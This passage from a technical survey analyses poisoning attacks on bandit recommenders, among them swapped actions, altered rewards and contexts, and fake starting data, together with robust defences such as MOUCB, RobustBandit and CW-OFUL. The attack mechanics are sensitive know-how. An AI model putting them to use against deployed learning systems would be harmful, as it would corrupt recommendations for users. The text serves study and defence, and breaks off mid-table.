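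Liu and Lai do not state how much random noise LinTS added to its estimates. If they used Agrawal and Goyal's formula, the noise scale $v$ would be about 2.95, close to LinUCB's factor. That would explain why the two learners perform so similarly under attack on the synthetic data, where their non-target choices differ by 0.5% for the white-box attack and 3% for the black-box attack.

Neither LinUCB nor LinTS is consistently harder to attack, and their order varies by dataset. Without an attack, LinTS pulled the poor target less often than LinUCB on the synthetic data and MovieLens, but slightly more often on Jester. Under attack, LinTS made more non-target choices than LinUCB on both Jester and MovieLens, and on MovieLens it needed 55% more interventions with a black-box attacker. The paper does not explain why the order changes.

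The white-box attack is least efficient on Jester, where LinUCB and LinTS each made about 90,000 non-target choices, compared with 19,000 on the synthetic data. One likely reason is that the target joke is the worst of the ten, or nearly so, for some users, and swapping actions cannot make other jokes look clearly worse for those users. Liu and Lai note that the target may be the worst arm in some rounds when $\alpha=0.2$.

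### Why the black-box attack costs more

On the synthetic data, LinUCB and LinTS made more than four times as many non-target choices under a black-box attacker as under a white-box attacker. Much of this increase follows from the limits on the mixing probability $q_t$.

The ten mean rewards in a synthetic context cluster around 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, and the lowest is typically about 0.78. With $\alpha=0.2$, the attacker wants the other arms to appear to have 80% of the target's mean reward, or 0.8 if the target's is 1. The white-box attacker can barely achieve this in a typical context, by executing the worst arm about nine times in ten. If the worst arm's mean reward is above 0.8, the formula for $q_t$ gives a negative number. A program that compares this number with a random draw between 0 and 1 would then execute the worst arm every time.

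The black-box attacker keeps $q_t$ at ½ or above, so it executes the target in at least half of the attacked rounds. The other arms therefore appear to yield a reward of about 0.89 at best, and the target's lead is 0.11 instead of 0.2. LinUCB's non-target pulls grow with the inverse square of the lead, so the smaller lead alone increases them by a factor of about 3.3.

The black-box attacker also has to find the worst arm, and its wide confidence margins slow the search. The published formula multiplies its confidence width by about 45 for non-target arms, roughly sixteen times LinUCB's factor. After 10,000 observations of an arm, the margin in a typical context is still about 1, which is more than the usual difference between the best and worst arms. An attacker with narrower margins might do better than these results.

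### How much epsilon-greedy explored

Liu and Lai do not state the schedule for $\varepsilon_t$, and the paper points to no code. The counts on the synthetic data nevertheless limit how often the learner can have explored. Let $E$ be the expected number of random rounds in a million. With ten arms, a tenth of them go to the target and nine tenths to other arms. Without an attack, random pulls of the target cannot exceed all pulls of the target, and under the white-box attack, random non-target pulls cannot exceed all non-target pulls. Apart from sampling error,

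$$\frac{E}{10}\le 2{,}124.6\;\Rightarrow\;E\le 21{,}246,\qquad \frac{9E}{10}\le 17{,}877.5\;\Rightarrow\;E\le 19{,}864 .$$

These are only upper limits, but $E$ is probably about 20,000, with random rounds accounting for almost all of both counts. If $E$ were much smaller, the remaining pulls in the two experiments would have to come from unrelated greedy choices that happened to give nearly the same limit.

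Several simple schedules give this total:

| Schedule, capped at 1 | Random rounds | Random non-target pulls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\varepsilon_t=0.02$ | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| $\varepsilon_t=10/\sqrt t$ | 19,900 | 17,910 |
| $\varepsilon_t=2{,}900/t$ | 19,800 | 17,860 |

The constant schedule fits to within 1%, but it would make the attack cost grow linearly, and Liu and Lai describe the curve as sublinear. It also predicts 122 more non-target pulls than the simulations recorded, about three times the standard error of an average over ten runs. The schedule $10/\sqrt t$ predicts only 32 too many. It also has a rounder constant than $2{,}900/t$, although the totals alone cannot distinguish the two. It is therefore plausible that epsilon-greedy explored at a rate of $10/\sqrt t$, but this is an inference.

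With that schedule, the learner made almost no greedy non-target choices under the white-box attack on synthetic data, and nearly all of the attack cost came from its random exploration. After subtracting random pulls, about 10,400 greedy non-target choices remain on Jester and 2,000 on MovieLens under the white-box attack. Under the black-box attack, the numbers are 8,700 on the synthetic data, 43,000 on Jester and 46,800 on MovieLens. The black-box attacker's early mistakes and smaller lead therefore affect epsilon-greedy too.

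### The bounds compared with the counts

Theorems 1 and 2 limit the attack cost against LinUCB, and the synthetic experiment supplies nearly all the numbers they need: $d=6$, $K=10$, $R=0.1$ and $L=S=\sqrt2$, with the settings above. The missing one is $\gamma$, the target's lowest mean reward over all contexts. It averages 0.5 for a randomly drawn arm. After a million rounds, LinUCB's factor $\beta$ is 2.90, the extra term $\rho$ for the mixing is 6.18, and the logarithm in the bound is 12.02. Theorem 1 then gives

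$$\frac{2\cdot6\cdot9}{(0.2\cdot0.5)^2}\times12.02\times(2\cdot2.90+6.18)^2\approx1.9\times10^{7},$$

and Theorem 2 gives

$$\frac{2\cdot6\cdot9}{(0.2\cdot0.5)^2}\times1{,}318^2\times12.02\times(2.90+6.18)^2\approx1.9\times10^{13}.$$

| Attack on LinUCB, synthetic data | Bound | Non-target choices observed | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White-box | 19 million | 18,981 | about 1,000 |
| Black-box | 19 trillion | 83,859 | about 220 million |

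Both bounds are larger than the million rounds simulated. An attacker can change at most one action per round, so no result of the simulation could have contradicted them. The bounds are informative only about how fast the number of changed actions grows over longer runs. For these settings, the first bound drops below the number of rounds only after about 27 million rounds, and the second after about $2\times10^{14}$. The uncertainty about $\gamma$ matters little, because $\gamma$ cannot exceed 1 in the synthetic data, and even that value would only divide both bounds by four.

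A rough calculation comes much closer to the white-box result than Theorem 1 does. In a typical context, LinUCB's width for an arm with $n$ pulls is about $\sqrt{6/n}$. LinUCB stops choosing the arm when $\beta\sqrt{6/n}$ falls below the target's lead of 0.2, which takes about 1,040 pulls, or 9,400 for nine arms. The observed number is twice that, perhaps because the attacker cannot always create the full lead. Theorem 1 gives about 2,000 times the rough estimate. A factor of 21 comes from doubling the margin and adding $\rho$, a factor of 4 from using the target's lowest reward instead of a typical one, and a factor of 24 from the general limit on squared widths.

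The synthetic data also violate the theorems' condition on $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.2$ and a target reward of 1, the condition requires the worst arm's reward to be at most 0.6, but it is typically about 0.78. A smaller $\alpha$ would not fully fix this, because all ten arms give a reward of almost exactly 1 when the last five entries of the context are close to zero. The attack therefore succeeds in the simulations in a setting that the proofs do not cover.

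The simulations provide less evidence about whether the attack cost grows like $\log^2T$ or $\log^3T$. Between 100,000 and a million rounds, $\log^2T$ grows by a factor of 1.4, $\log^3T$ by 1.7 and $\sqrt T$ by 3.2. Liu and Lai plot the curves but do not estimate a growth rate from them.

### Targets that are sometimes the worst arm

Liu and Lai reused the synthetic set-up to attack learners designed to resist tampering, such as RobustBandit, and to test two of the attack's assumptions. To test the first, they varied how often the target was the worst arm, setting this to about 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of contexts. They again ran all three learners for a million rounds with $\alpha=0.2$.

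The attack cost rose roughly in proportion to the share of contexts in which the target was the worst arm, because no swap in those contexts can produce a reward with a lower mean than the target's. Liu and Lai conclude that the attack remains efficient when this share is small. If a learner kept choosing other arms in those contexts and the attacker kept responding, a share of 0.1% would add only about 1,000 changed actions to the roughly 18,000 that the white-box attack already needs. A share of 10% would add about 100,000.

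The test varies the share but not the number of rounds. If the learner kept choosing other arms in a fixed share of contexts, the attack cost would grow in proportion to $T$, and the attack would fail Garcelon and colleagues' criterion for success, which is a total cost sublinear in $T$. The attacker could still get the target pulled in most rounds, but would have to interfere in a constant share of them.

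### Negative rewards

The second test uses rewards scaled to lie between −1 and 1. To make the means positive in their calculations, the white-box attacker adds 3 to the true means and the black-box attacker adds 3 to every reward it observes. The learners still receive the rewards without the added 3. Liu and Lai report that both attacks worked on all three learners.

Adding such a large constant makes the condition on $\alpha$ harder to meet. With $\alpha=0.2$, it becomes

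$$\mu_{\text{worst}}+3\le0.6\,(\mu_{\text{target}}+3),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \mu_{\text{worst}}\le0.6\,\mu_{\text{target}}-1.2 .$$

No mean reward is below −1, so the condition fails in every context where the target's mean is below ⅓. For an attacker with accurate estimates, the mixing formula then gives a $q_t$ below ½. The black-box attacker raises it to ½ and chooses with equal probability between the target and the arm it believes to be worst. In those contexts, the attack works without the precise mixing the proofs rely on, as long as the other arms look worse than the target.

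## Experiments with other attacks, and when randomness helps

In Liu and Lai's simulations, action poisoning worked about as well against epsilon-greedy and LinTS, which choose partly at random, as it did against LinUCB. Experiments with other attacks had more mixed results, and in one of them LinTS resisted an attack that succeeded against LinUCB. The outcome depends largely on whether the attacker has to predict the learner's choice.

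### Altered rewards without contexts

Jun and colleagues attacked epsilon-greedy and UCB, both without contexts, by changing rewards after the learner had chosen. Their attacker does not know the mean rewards. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm $i$, the attacker lowers the reward just enough that the arm's recorded average satisfies

$$\hat\mu_i\le\hat\mu_{\text{target}}-2\beta(N_{\text{target}}) .$$

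Here $\beta(N)$ is the likely error of an average of $N$ rewards, the same margin that Liu and Lai subtract in their attack on UCB. Subtracting it twice leaves room for the target's average to fall later, so every greedy choice goes to the target.

The random rounds are what the attacker pays for. Each non-target arm gets about $\frac1K\sum\varepsilon_t$ random pulls, and after each one the attacker has to cancel roughly the arm's lead over the target. To leading order, the total change in reward is therefore

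$$\Big(\sum_i\Delta_i\Big)\cdot\frac1K\sum_{t=1}^T\varepsilon_t ,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is arm $i$'s lead over the target, or zero if it has none. In the three-arm example only the best arm has a lead, of 0.3. Over a million rounds the formula gives about 190 units of reward for $\varepsilon_t=\min(1,200/t)$, 200 for $1/\sqrt t$ and 10,000 for a constant 0.1. The attacker doesn't need to foresee any of the random pulls. It waits for them and corrects the reward.

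The attacker can also make UCB explore less by pushing each non-target arm's average reward a further $\Delta_0$ below the target's. UCB then pulls each non-target arm at most $2+(9\sigma^2/\Delta_0^2)\log T$ times. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a million rounds, this limit is 126 pulls for $\Delta_0=0.1$ and 15 for $\Delta_0=0.3$. No choice of $\Delta_0$ reduces epsilon-greedy's exploration, because its random rounds don't depend on the rewards.

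Zuo extended this with an attack that keeps UCB's pulls of each non-target arm to order $\log\log T$ without knowing the horizon. Zuo also suggested that UCB may be the easiest bandit algorithm to exploit, compared with randomised ones such as epsilon-greedy. That ranking relies on false rewards lower than any real arm would give, so it doesn't carry over to action poisoning.

### Altered rewards with contexts

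Garcelon and colleagues ran reward attacks on LinUCB, LinTS and epsilon-greedy in the disjoint linear model. They also attacked Exp4, which chooses at random among experts' recommendations and is designed for rewards that may change arbitrarily. They ran each learner on 40 random problems of a million rounds each. Some problems were synthetic, with ten arms and ten possible contexts of 30 entries each. The others used 40 jokes from Jester or 3,794 films from MovieLens, with fitted reward models.

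The experiments tested two attacks. The first replaces the reward from every non-target arm with noise that averages zero, the bottom of the range of true means. The second is adaptive. It records the rewards before altering them and uses these records to lower each reward only as much as seems necessary. The table gives the share of rounds in which each learner pulled the single target arm.

| Learner | Attack | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
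| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinUCB | None | 8.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| | Zero rewards | 99.6% | 86.2% | 93.2% |
| | Adaptive | 99.6% | 92.1% | 94.5% |
| Epsilon-greedy | None | 11.1% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| | Zero rewards | 99.98% | 99.96% | 99.93% |
| | Adaptive | 99.98% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| LinTS | None | 9.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| | Zero rewards | 97.8% | 78.5% | 84.6% |
| | Adaptive | 99.9% | 97.7% | 99.0% |
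| Exp4 | None | 9.4% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| | Zero rewards | 99.4% | 98.8% | 93.4% |
| | Adaptive | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.6% |

Both attacks captured all four learners. On all three datasets, LinTS pulled the target less often than LinUCB under the zero-reward attack but more often under the adaptive one, so its random draws gave no consistent protection. The attacks captured epsilon-greedy most thoroughly, as in Liu and Lai's simulations.

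The epsilon-greedy results do not match the paper's stated settings. With $\varepsilon_t=1/\sqrt t$, a million rounds should include about 2,000 random ones, and with ten arms about 1,800 of those should go to non-target arms. In the synthetic experiments, the learner pulled non-target arms fewer than 200 times, so it probably explored less than the paper states. This hardly affects the conclusion, because even with 1,800 such pulls the learner would choose the target arm in 99.8% of rounds.

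### Altered contexts

Garcelon and colleagues' other main attack is context poisoning. In each round, the attacker

1. sees the true context $x_t$ and works out which arm LinUCB would pull;
2. does nothing if that arm is a target, and otherwise shows the learner the enlarged context $ax_t$, with $a>1$;
3. leaves the reward alone, so it still depends on the true context.

Enlarging a context multiplies LinUCB's estimates and margins by the same factor, so the learner still pulls the arm the attacker expected. But it then records an ordinary reward with an unusually large context, which makes its estimate of the arm's reward per unit of context low. The attacker multiplies the context by $a=2/\nu$, where $\nu$ is a known lower bound on the target's reward.

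In the three-arm example, $\nu=0.6$ and $a=3.33$. The learner sees the best arm earn 0.9 in a context of 3.33, so its estimate of that arm's reward in the ordinary context of 1 settles at 0.27. The attack doesn't change the target arm's data, so the estimate for that arm stays at 0.6.

The experiment used a set of target arms, three tenths of all arms, chosen at random. This is why the learners pulled targets in roughly 30% of rounds without an attack:

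| Learner | Attack | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinUCB | None | 28.91% | 26.59% | 31.13% |
| | Context | 98.55% | 98.36% | 99.61% |
| Epsilon-greedy | None | 25.7% | 25.85% | 31.78% |
| | Context | 89.71% | 99.85% | 99.92% |
| LinTS | None | 27.2% | 26.10% | 33.24% |
| | Context | 30.93% | 97.26% | 98.82% |

On the synthetic data, the attack had little effect on LinTS. Garcelon and colleagues suspect that LinTS's random draws sometimes made it pull a target arm when the attacker had enlarged the context, so the attack made the arm it was meant to promote look worse. Their proof that the attack succeeds covers only LinUCB because it assumes that the attacker knows in advance which arm the learner will pull, and the attacker cannot be sure of this when the learner's choice depends on random draws.

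In the three-arm example, a context of 3.33 counts eleven times as much in the least-squares estimate as a context of 1. If such mistakes enlarge the contexts in a quarter of the target's recorded pulls, the target's estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.27, level with the best arm's false estimate. The opposite mistake also hurts the attacker. When it expects the target and LinTS draws the best arm, the learner records an unaltered reward and context.

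Epsilon-greedy's greedy choice is predictable and its random rounds become rare as epsilon decays, so the attacker has fewer chances to make a mistake. This may be why its results were much closer to LinUCB's than to LinTS's.

This is weak evidence for LinTS as a defence. The attack made LinTS settle on the target arms on both datasets built from real ratings, and Garcelon and colleagues do not explain why the synthetic case differed. They generated one random problem for that case and ran each learner on it 20 times, so the 30.93% may reflect a peculiarity of that problem. LinTS's regret also grew linearly under attack on every dataset, including the synthetic one, so it kept making poor recommendations there even though the attacker failed to promote the target arms.

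Another experiment gave the attacker control of one user's context, as if malware had infected that user's device. The attacker searched for the smallest change that would make the learner pull the worst arm for that user. An exact search succeeded against LinUCB in 88% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, and against epsilon-greedy in more than 99.9%. For LinTS, the exact calculation is intractable, so the attacker used an approximation that aims for a 95% chance of success. It worked in 18% of cases on the synthetic data, 80% on Jester and 6% on MovieLens. A similar approximation had similar success rates against LinUCB, with 14%, 98% and 4% on the same three datasets. The low rates for LinTS therefore come largely from the approximation rather than the learner's randomness.

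### Before or after the choice

Suppose LinTS is equally likely to choose the best arm or the target arm in the next round. An attacker who alters contexts must act before that choice, so it will predict the wrong arm half the time. An attacker who alters rewards or actions can wait until after the choice. In action poisoning, the attacker then needs to know only whether the chosen arm is the target. Its next step is the same whether the learner used a confidence bound, a draw from a normal distribution or a uniform random choice.

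Random choice can therefore hinder an attack that depends on predicting the learner's choice, but against action poisoning it can only increase the number of non-target choices that the attacker has to redirect.

Even against an attacker who must predict the learner's choices, randomness protects the learner only while those choices are unpredictable. Once LinTS has enough data for one arm to lead clearly, an attacker who knows its estimates can predict its choices nearly as well as LinUCB's.

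### Neural learners

*AdvBandit*, an attack that Telikani and Gandomi published in March 2026, also alters contexts before the learner chooses. It targets learners that estimate rewards with neural networks, plus one robust linear learner. NeuralUCB and Neural-LinUCB add a confidence margin to the network's estimates, while NeuralTS draws random scores, as Thompson sampling does.

The attacker sees contexts and choices but no rewards, and has no access to the learner's network. It trains its own model to imitate the learner's recent choices and retrains it every 100 rounds. It uses this model to find small changes to the context, at most 0.3 per entry, that should make the learner pull a bad arm. In the standard set-up, it attacks 200 of 5,000 rounds. Each round offers ten arms, one of which earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn nothing.

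On data from the review site Yelp, the attacks succeeded in 78.8% of attempts against NeuralUCB, 76.6% against Neural-LinUCB and 66.0% against NeuralTS. NeuralTS also had consistently lower regret than the two deterministic learners. Telikani and Gandomi credit its stochastic choice of arms, which makes altering any single context a less reliable attack.

The result fits the principle about timing, but there are other possible explanations. The attacker's model scores arms the way an upper-confidence-bound learner does, by adding a margin for uncertainty to an estimate, so it may imitate such learners better than it imitates NeuralTS. NeuralTS may also learn these tasks faster even without an attack, which would explain part of its lower regret. The study did not include epsilon-greedy.

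The attacker also had a different aim. In each round it picks a new target, whichever arm its model rates lowest, and tries to trick the learner in that round. Action poisoning instead builds up a false record until the learner prefers one fixed arm by itself. A learner that resists a third of one-off deceptions could still have no protection against a steadily corrupted record. Telikani and Gandomi used Liu and Lai's method as a baseline, but with a fixed perturbation of 0.3 in every round. That seems to be a setting for altered contexts, so the comparison is probably weak evidence about swapped actions.

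### Fake records added during learning

Some attackers act before the learner chooses an arm but don't need to predict its choice. In the fake-data attack by Zeng and colleagues, published in May 2025, each false record consists of an arm and a reward within the valid range. The attacker chooses the arm, so the learner's randomness cannot assign the record to the wrong one. The study covers learners without contexts and leaves contextual bandits to future work.

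Against UCB, the attacker waits until a non-target arm $i$ has $\log T/\delta_0^2$ pulls, where $\delta_0$ is a setting of the attack. The attacker then inserts enough minimum-reward records to push the arm's average well below the target's. UCB's margin for that arm is now too narrow to make up the difference until about round $e^{N_i\delta_0^2}$, after the run has ended.

With ten films, the least popular one as the target and $\delta_0=0.2$, UCB pulled the target in 99.68% of a million rounds. Nearly all the other rounds came from the waiting period, when UCB pulled each of the nine other arms 346 times, or 0.31% of rounds in total. When the attacker inserted the same number of false records at random times, UCB pulled the target in only 0.02% of rounds.

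Thompson sampling did no better, pulling the target in 99.99% of rounds after an average of fewer than 18 false records in total. When the timing was random, it pulled the target in 0.01% of rounds. The two experiments used different rewards and different values of $\delta_0$, so we cannot compare the percentages to judge which learner is easier to attack. Random scores did not stop this attacker, though. A false record lowers the arm's average and raises its count, which narrows the distribution that Thompson sampling draws from.

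For epsilon-greedy, Zeng and colleagues give a bound but no experiment. A suppressed arm still gets random pulls, and unlike under action poisoning, these pulls bring in true rewards, because this attacker cannot alter them. The attacker must insert enough false records to outweigh all the true rewards the arm has received and will receive.

In the three-arm example with clicks, the attacker needs one false zero for every two honest rewards to keep the best arm's average below 0.6. Over a million rounds, ignoring chance variation, the attacker needs about 320 false records if $\varepsilon_t=\min(1,200/t)$, but about 16,700 if epsilon stays at 0.1. With constant epsilon, the number of false records grows in proportion to the horizon, so the attack no longer counts as successful under the usual definition.

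### Poisoned starting data

Companies often start a bandit learner with records from an older system. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, October 2026) studies an attacker who can add false records to this starting data but can do nothing once the learner is running. The learners again use no contexts. The paper measures the size of an attack by the number of false records, some of which make the target look better while others make its rivals look worse.

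The hardest target is an arm whose true mean is close to the lowest possible reward, because its real rewards keep lowering its average. The attack on Thompson sampling still makes the learner pull such a target in every round after deployment, with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The attack cost is of order $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$, the same as for UCB. In the experiments, both learners pulled only the target in every repetition.

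Epsilon-greedy pulled the target in every greedy round and chose other arms only in its scheduled random pulls. The analysis assumes that the attacker wrote the entire starting record. For the schedule $\varepsilon_t=\min(1,cK/t)$, the attack cost is of order $\sqrt{TK\log T}$, which grows more slowly than the cost for the other two learners.

Zeng and colleagues trace the difference to how each learner's exploration responds to data. UCB's margin and the spread of Thompson sampling's scores both shrink like $1/\sqrt{N_i}$. The attacker can raise $N_i$ with false records, so it has to insert enough of them to stop the exploration altogether. Epsilon-greedy's exploration schedule doesn't depend on the data, so the attacker lets the random pulls happen and inserts just enough false records to outweigh the rewards from those pulls.

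With ten arms, a million rounds, rewards between 0 and 1, $\sigma=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the leading terms come to about 124,000 false records for UCB and 161,000 for Thompson sampling. For epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon_t=\min(1,10/t)$, the construction uses about 31,000, and at most 234 later pulls go to other arms. Randomness this sparse lets an attacker capture the learner with fewer false records. With epsilon constant at 0.1, the same formula gives about 610,000 false records, more than half the length of the run. The attack needs so many because random pulls keep producing honest rewards, but the learner must then choose at random in a tenth of all rounds, even when no one is attacking.

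## Modified learners that limit the damage

Epsilon-greedy, LinUCB and LinTS treat every recorded reward as genuine. Several researchers have modified such learners to tolerate a limited amount of false feedback. Most of this work concerns attackers who alter rewards, but some of it covers swapped actions, because a swap can change the recorded reward only by a bounded amount.

### Swaps as changes of reward

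Suppose the learner chooses arm $i$ in context $x_t$ and the attacker executes arm $j$. The learner records

$$\langle x_t,\theta_j\rangle+\eta_t=\langle x_t,\theta_i\rangle+c_t+\eta_t,\qquad c_t=\langle x_t,\theta_j-\theta_i\rangle .$$

The learner would have recorded the same thing if the attacker had let arm $i$ through and added $c_t$ to the reward. This change cannot exceed $D$, the largest gap between two arms' mean rewards in any context. An attacker who swaps $A$ actions therefore changes the rewards by a total of at most $C=DA$. In the three-arm example $D$ is 0.7, so 1,000 swaps change the rewards by a total of at most 700.

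A guarantee against altered rewards carries over to swaps only if it allows the attacker to act after seeing the learner's choice. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) allow this in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. Their attacker sees the chosen arm and its reward before deciding on a change. This makes it stronger than an attacker who swaps actions, because a swap has to happen before the environment draws the reward. In their paper, $C$ is the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards the learner receives.

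*Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021) defines $C$ differently. The attacker fixes a change to every arm's reward before the learner chooses, and $C$ is the sum of the largest change in each round. Action poisoning fits this definition if the attacker decides in advance which arm it will execute for each possible choice. But $C$ then also counts the rounds in which the learner chooses the target and the attacker does nothing. An attacker that would redirect the best arm to the worst adds 0.7 in every round, or 700,000 over a million rounds, even if it swaps only 40 actions. The paper's regret bound for an unknown $C$ grows like $C^2\sqrt T$, so it gives no useful guarantee here.

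Both papers assume that all arms share one parameter vector. Their results apply to separate vectors after stacking, which replaces $d$ with $Kd$.

### MOUCB: a margin for the largest possible shift

Liu and Lai published a defence, MOUCB ("maximum offset UCB"), in the same 2020 paper as their attack on UCB. It works without contexts and needs an upper limit $A$ on the number of swaps. If the learner has pulled an arm $N$ times, $A$ swaps can shift that arm's average by at most $AD/N$, and MOUCB adds this amount to the usual margin.

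The learner doesn't know $D$, so it has to find an upper limit for that too:

1. It pulls every arm $2A$ times.
2. From then on, it computes
$$\hat D=2\max_{i,j}\big(\hat\mu_i-\hat\mu_j+\beta(N_i)+\beta(N_j)\big),$$
where $\hat\mu_i$ is arm $i$'s average and $\beta(N_i)$ is its ordinary margin.
3. It pulls the arm with the highest value of
$$\hat\mu_i+\beta(N_i)+\frac{A}{N_i}\hat D .$$

The opening pulls put at least $2A$ rewards in every record, so $A$ swaps can hide at most half of the true gap between the best and worst arms. Doubling the observed gap is therefore enough to keep the best arm's score above its true mean, whatever the attacker does. The learner keeps returning to that arm until it has so many rewards that $A$ false ones have little effect.

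MOUCB's regret is of order $\max(\log T, A)$. Liu and Lai simulated ten arms with means from 0.1 to 1.0. The attacker could swap up to 2,000 actions, and the learner assumed a limit of 3,000. Over ten million rounds, MOUCB pulled the best arm almost as often under attack as UCB did without an attack. This held even when the attacker knew the true means and always redirected to the worst arm. Ordinary UCB had linear regret under the same attacks.

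MOUCB gives up some performance for this protection even when no one attacks. Its opening phase alone takes 60,000 rounds. With noise of 0.1, the proved upper bound on its regret is about 68,000 over the ten million rounds. UCB's selection rule implies a regret of about 40 without an attack, but about four million if the attacker makes it settle on the target, whose mean was 0.6. A designer who thinks an attack reasonably likely would therefore accept MOUCB's extra regret. The guarantee no longer holds, however, if the designer sets $A$ too low.

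### RobustBandit: learning the attacker's budget

Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2022), in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, apply a similar idea to LinUCB. Their attacker also acts after seeing the choice. If the learner knows an upper limit $C'$ on the total change in reward, it replaces LinUCB's factor $\beta_t$ with

$$\beta_t+\gamma_tC',$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the square root of the summed squared widths of all past pulls. The regret is then of order $d(C'+1)\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

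RobustBandit handles an unknown budget. It divides the run into epochs and restarts LinUCB at the start of each, discarding the old records and any false rewards in them. For each epoch, a second bandit algorithm, EXP3, picks a value of $C'$ from the list 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, favouring values that have earned high rewards in earlier epochs. The regret bound is of order $\sqrt d\,(C+1)T^{3/4}+d^{3/2}CT^{1/4}$.

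Zhao and colleagues dispute the proof in a 2021 version of the paper. They argue that the proof applies a bound for a run that uses the right $C'$ throughout to a run that keeps changing $C'$. In the published version, the algorithm restarts at each epoch, and Ding and colleagues describe the restarts as necessary for the analysis.

In tests over a million rounds, with a total budget of 100 for altering rewards, RobustBandit had lower regret than LinUCB, LinTS and a greedy learner on simulated data and on film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix. A variant without restarts did much better still, but it has no proven guarantee.

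Liu and Lai then ran their action-poisoning attacks against RobustBandit on their synthetic data, also for a million rounds. Both the white-box and the black-box attack made RobustBandit pull the target in all but a sublinear number of rounds, at a sublinear attack cost. They attribute this to the regret bound, because if regret grows like $C\sqrt T$, an attack with $C$ of order $\sqrt T$ is enough to make it linear.

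That rate applies to the version that is given the attack budget $C$ in advance. RobustBandit's bound is weaker and becomes linear once $C$ reaches about $T^{1/4}$, which is 32 for a million rounds. Against plain LinUCB on the same data, the white-box attack altered rewards by roughly 0.2 in each of about 19,000 rounds, or about 4,000 in total. The two experiments are therefore compatible, because RobustBandit withstood a budget of 100 and failed against an attacker with no fixed budget.

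When the upper bound becomes linear, it no longer guarantees sublinear regret, but it doesn't explain why the learner fails. Part of the reason may be that the upper layer, EXP3, learns from the same poisoned feedback. In the three-arm example under the mixing attack, the reward per round is 0.6 in an epoch spent on the target and 0.48 in an epoch spent on other arms. A large $C'$ makes the learner try the other arms more often, so EXP3 receives lower rewards for large values of $C'$ and shifts towards smaller, less cautious ones.

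### CW-OFUL: less weight for uncertain observations

Widening the margin multiplies the regret by the attacker's budget. He and colleagues avoid this by changing the estimate itself. Their algorithm is CW-OFUL, a confidence-weighted form of the shared-vector LinUCB that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues analysed. It gives each observation the weight

$$u_t=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{h}{\sqrt{x_t^\top V^{-1}x_t}}\right\},$$

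where $x_t$ now stands for the feature vector of the chosen arm and $h$ is a threshold. An observation counts in full if the learner was already fairly certain about that arm in that context, and counts for less the more uncertain it was. The weights enter both records:

$$V=\lambda I+\sum u_sx_sx_s^\top,\qquad b=\sum u_sr_sx_s .$$

The learner then picks the arm with the highest estimate plus margin, as LinUCB does.

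An early false reward does the most harm because there is little other evidence to offset it. For a single arm with one feature equal to 1, $\lambda=1$ and $h=0.1$, the first reward gets a weight of 0.1 and the fifth a weight of 0.12, so the first five together count for about half an ordinary observation. The weight reaches 1 only after about 180 pulls. Earlier, with $\beta$ fixed at 1, five false rewards made LinUCB abandon the best arm for good. With these weights, they would barely narrow that arm's margin.

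The proof measures each error in the estimate relative to the learner's uncertainty. On that scale, a change of $c_s$ in a reward shifts the estimate by at most $|c_s|$ times the observation's weight times its width. The weight keeps the product of the last two at or below $h$, so all the changes together shift the estimate by at most $hC$. If the learner knows $C$ and sets

$$h=\frac{R\sqrt d+\sqrt\lambda\,S}{C},$$

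this shift is no larger than the margin it needs for ordinary noise.

Low weights also slow down honest learning. But a weight below 1 means that the width exceeded $h$, and the limit on squared widths implies that the widths in all such rounds add up to at most about $d/h$. Multiplied by a margin factor of order $\sqrt d$, this adds regret of order $dC$. The total is of order

$$d\sqrt T+dC,$$

up to logarithmic factors. The budget now adds to the regret instead of multiplying $\sqrt T$, and the regret stays sublinear as long as $C$ grows more slowly than $T$, apart from those factors.

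If $C$ is unknown, the learner uses a guess $\bar C$ instead. The regret is of order $d\sqrt T+d\bar C$ if $C\le\bar C$, and otherwise there is no useful guarantee. He et al. suggest $\bar C=\sqrt T$, which keeps the worst-case regret without an attack at order $d\sqrt T$.

### Robust versions of LinTS and epsilon-greedy

Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, gave LinTS the same weights. Their learner draws its random vector from a normal distribution centred on the weighted estimate, with a spread set by the weighted matrix. If the learner is given the budget $C$, its regret is at most of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T+d^{3/2}C$, up to logarithmic factors. If it is not, its regret is still at most of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, up to the same factors, for budgets up to $\sqrt T$. The attacker again sees the chosen arm before acting, so the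 result also covers swaps.

For arms without contexts, Xu and colleagues instead add $\bar C/(n+1)$ to the centre of an arm's scores after $n$ pulls, which is close to MOUCB's correction. The constant in the proof contains $e^{64}$, about $6\times10^{27}$, so the bound is useless at any realistic horizon. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the constant is large and use simulations to show that the algorithm works in practice.

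The contextual simulation had five arms, 5,000 rounds and a budget of 200 units of altered reward. Plain LinUCB and LinTS accumulated regret rapidly, while robust LinTS soon found the best arm and mostly stayed with it. Robust LinTS did slightly worse than CW-OFUL when both were given the budget and significantly better when neither was. The budget was nearly three times $\sqrt T$, so the version that was not given the budget succeeded outside the range its theorem covers. These attacks altered rewards, and the paper did not test swapped actions.

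There is less evidence that modifying epsilon-greedy limits the damage. Liu and Lai cite a 2020 proof by Feng and colleagues that modified forms of epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling can withstand self-interested reward poisoning, where each arm manipulates its own reward to attract more pulls, as when a restaurant inflates its own ratings. The proof does not apply to action poisoning, where the restaurant would leave its own record alone and corrupt its competitors' records.

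### The price of robustness

These learners differ in what they have to know about the attacker:

| Learner | Required knowledge | Order of regret under attack | Attacks in the tests above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
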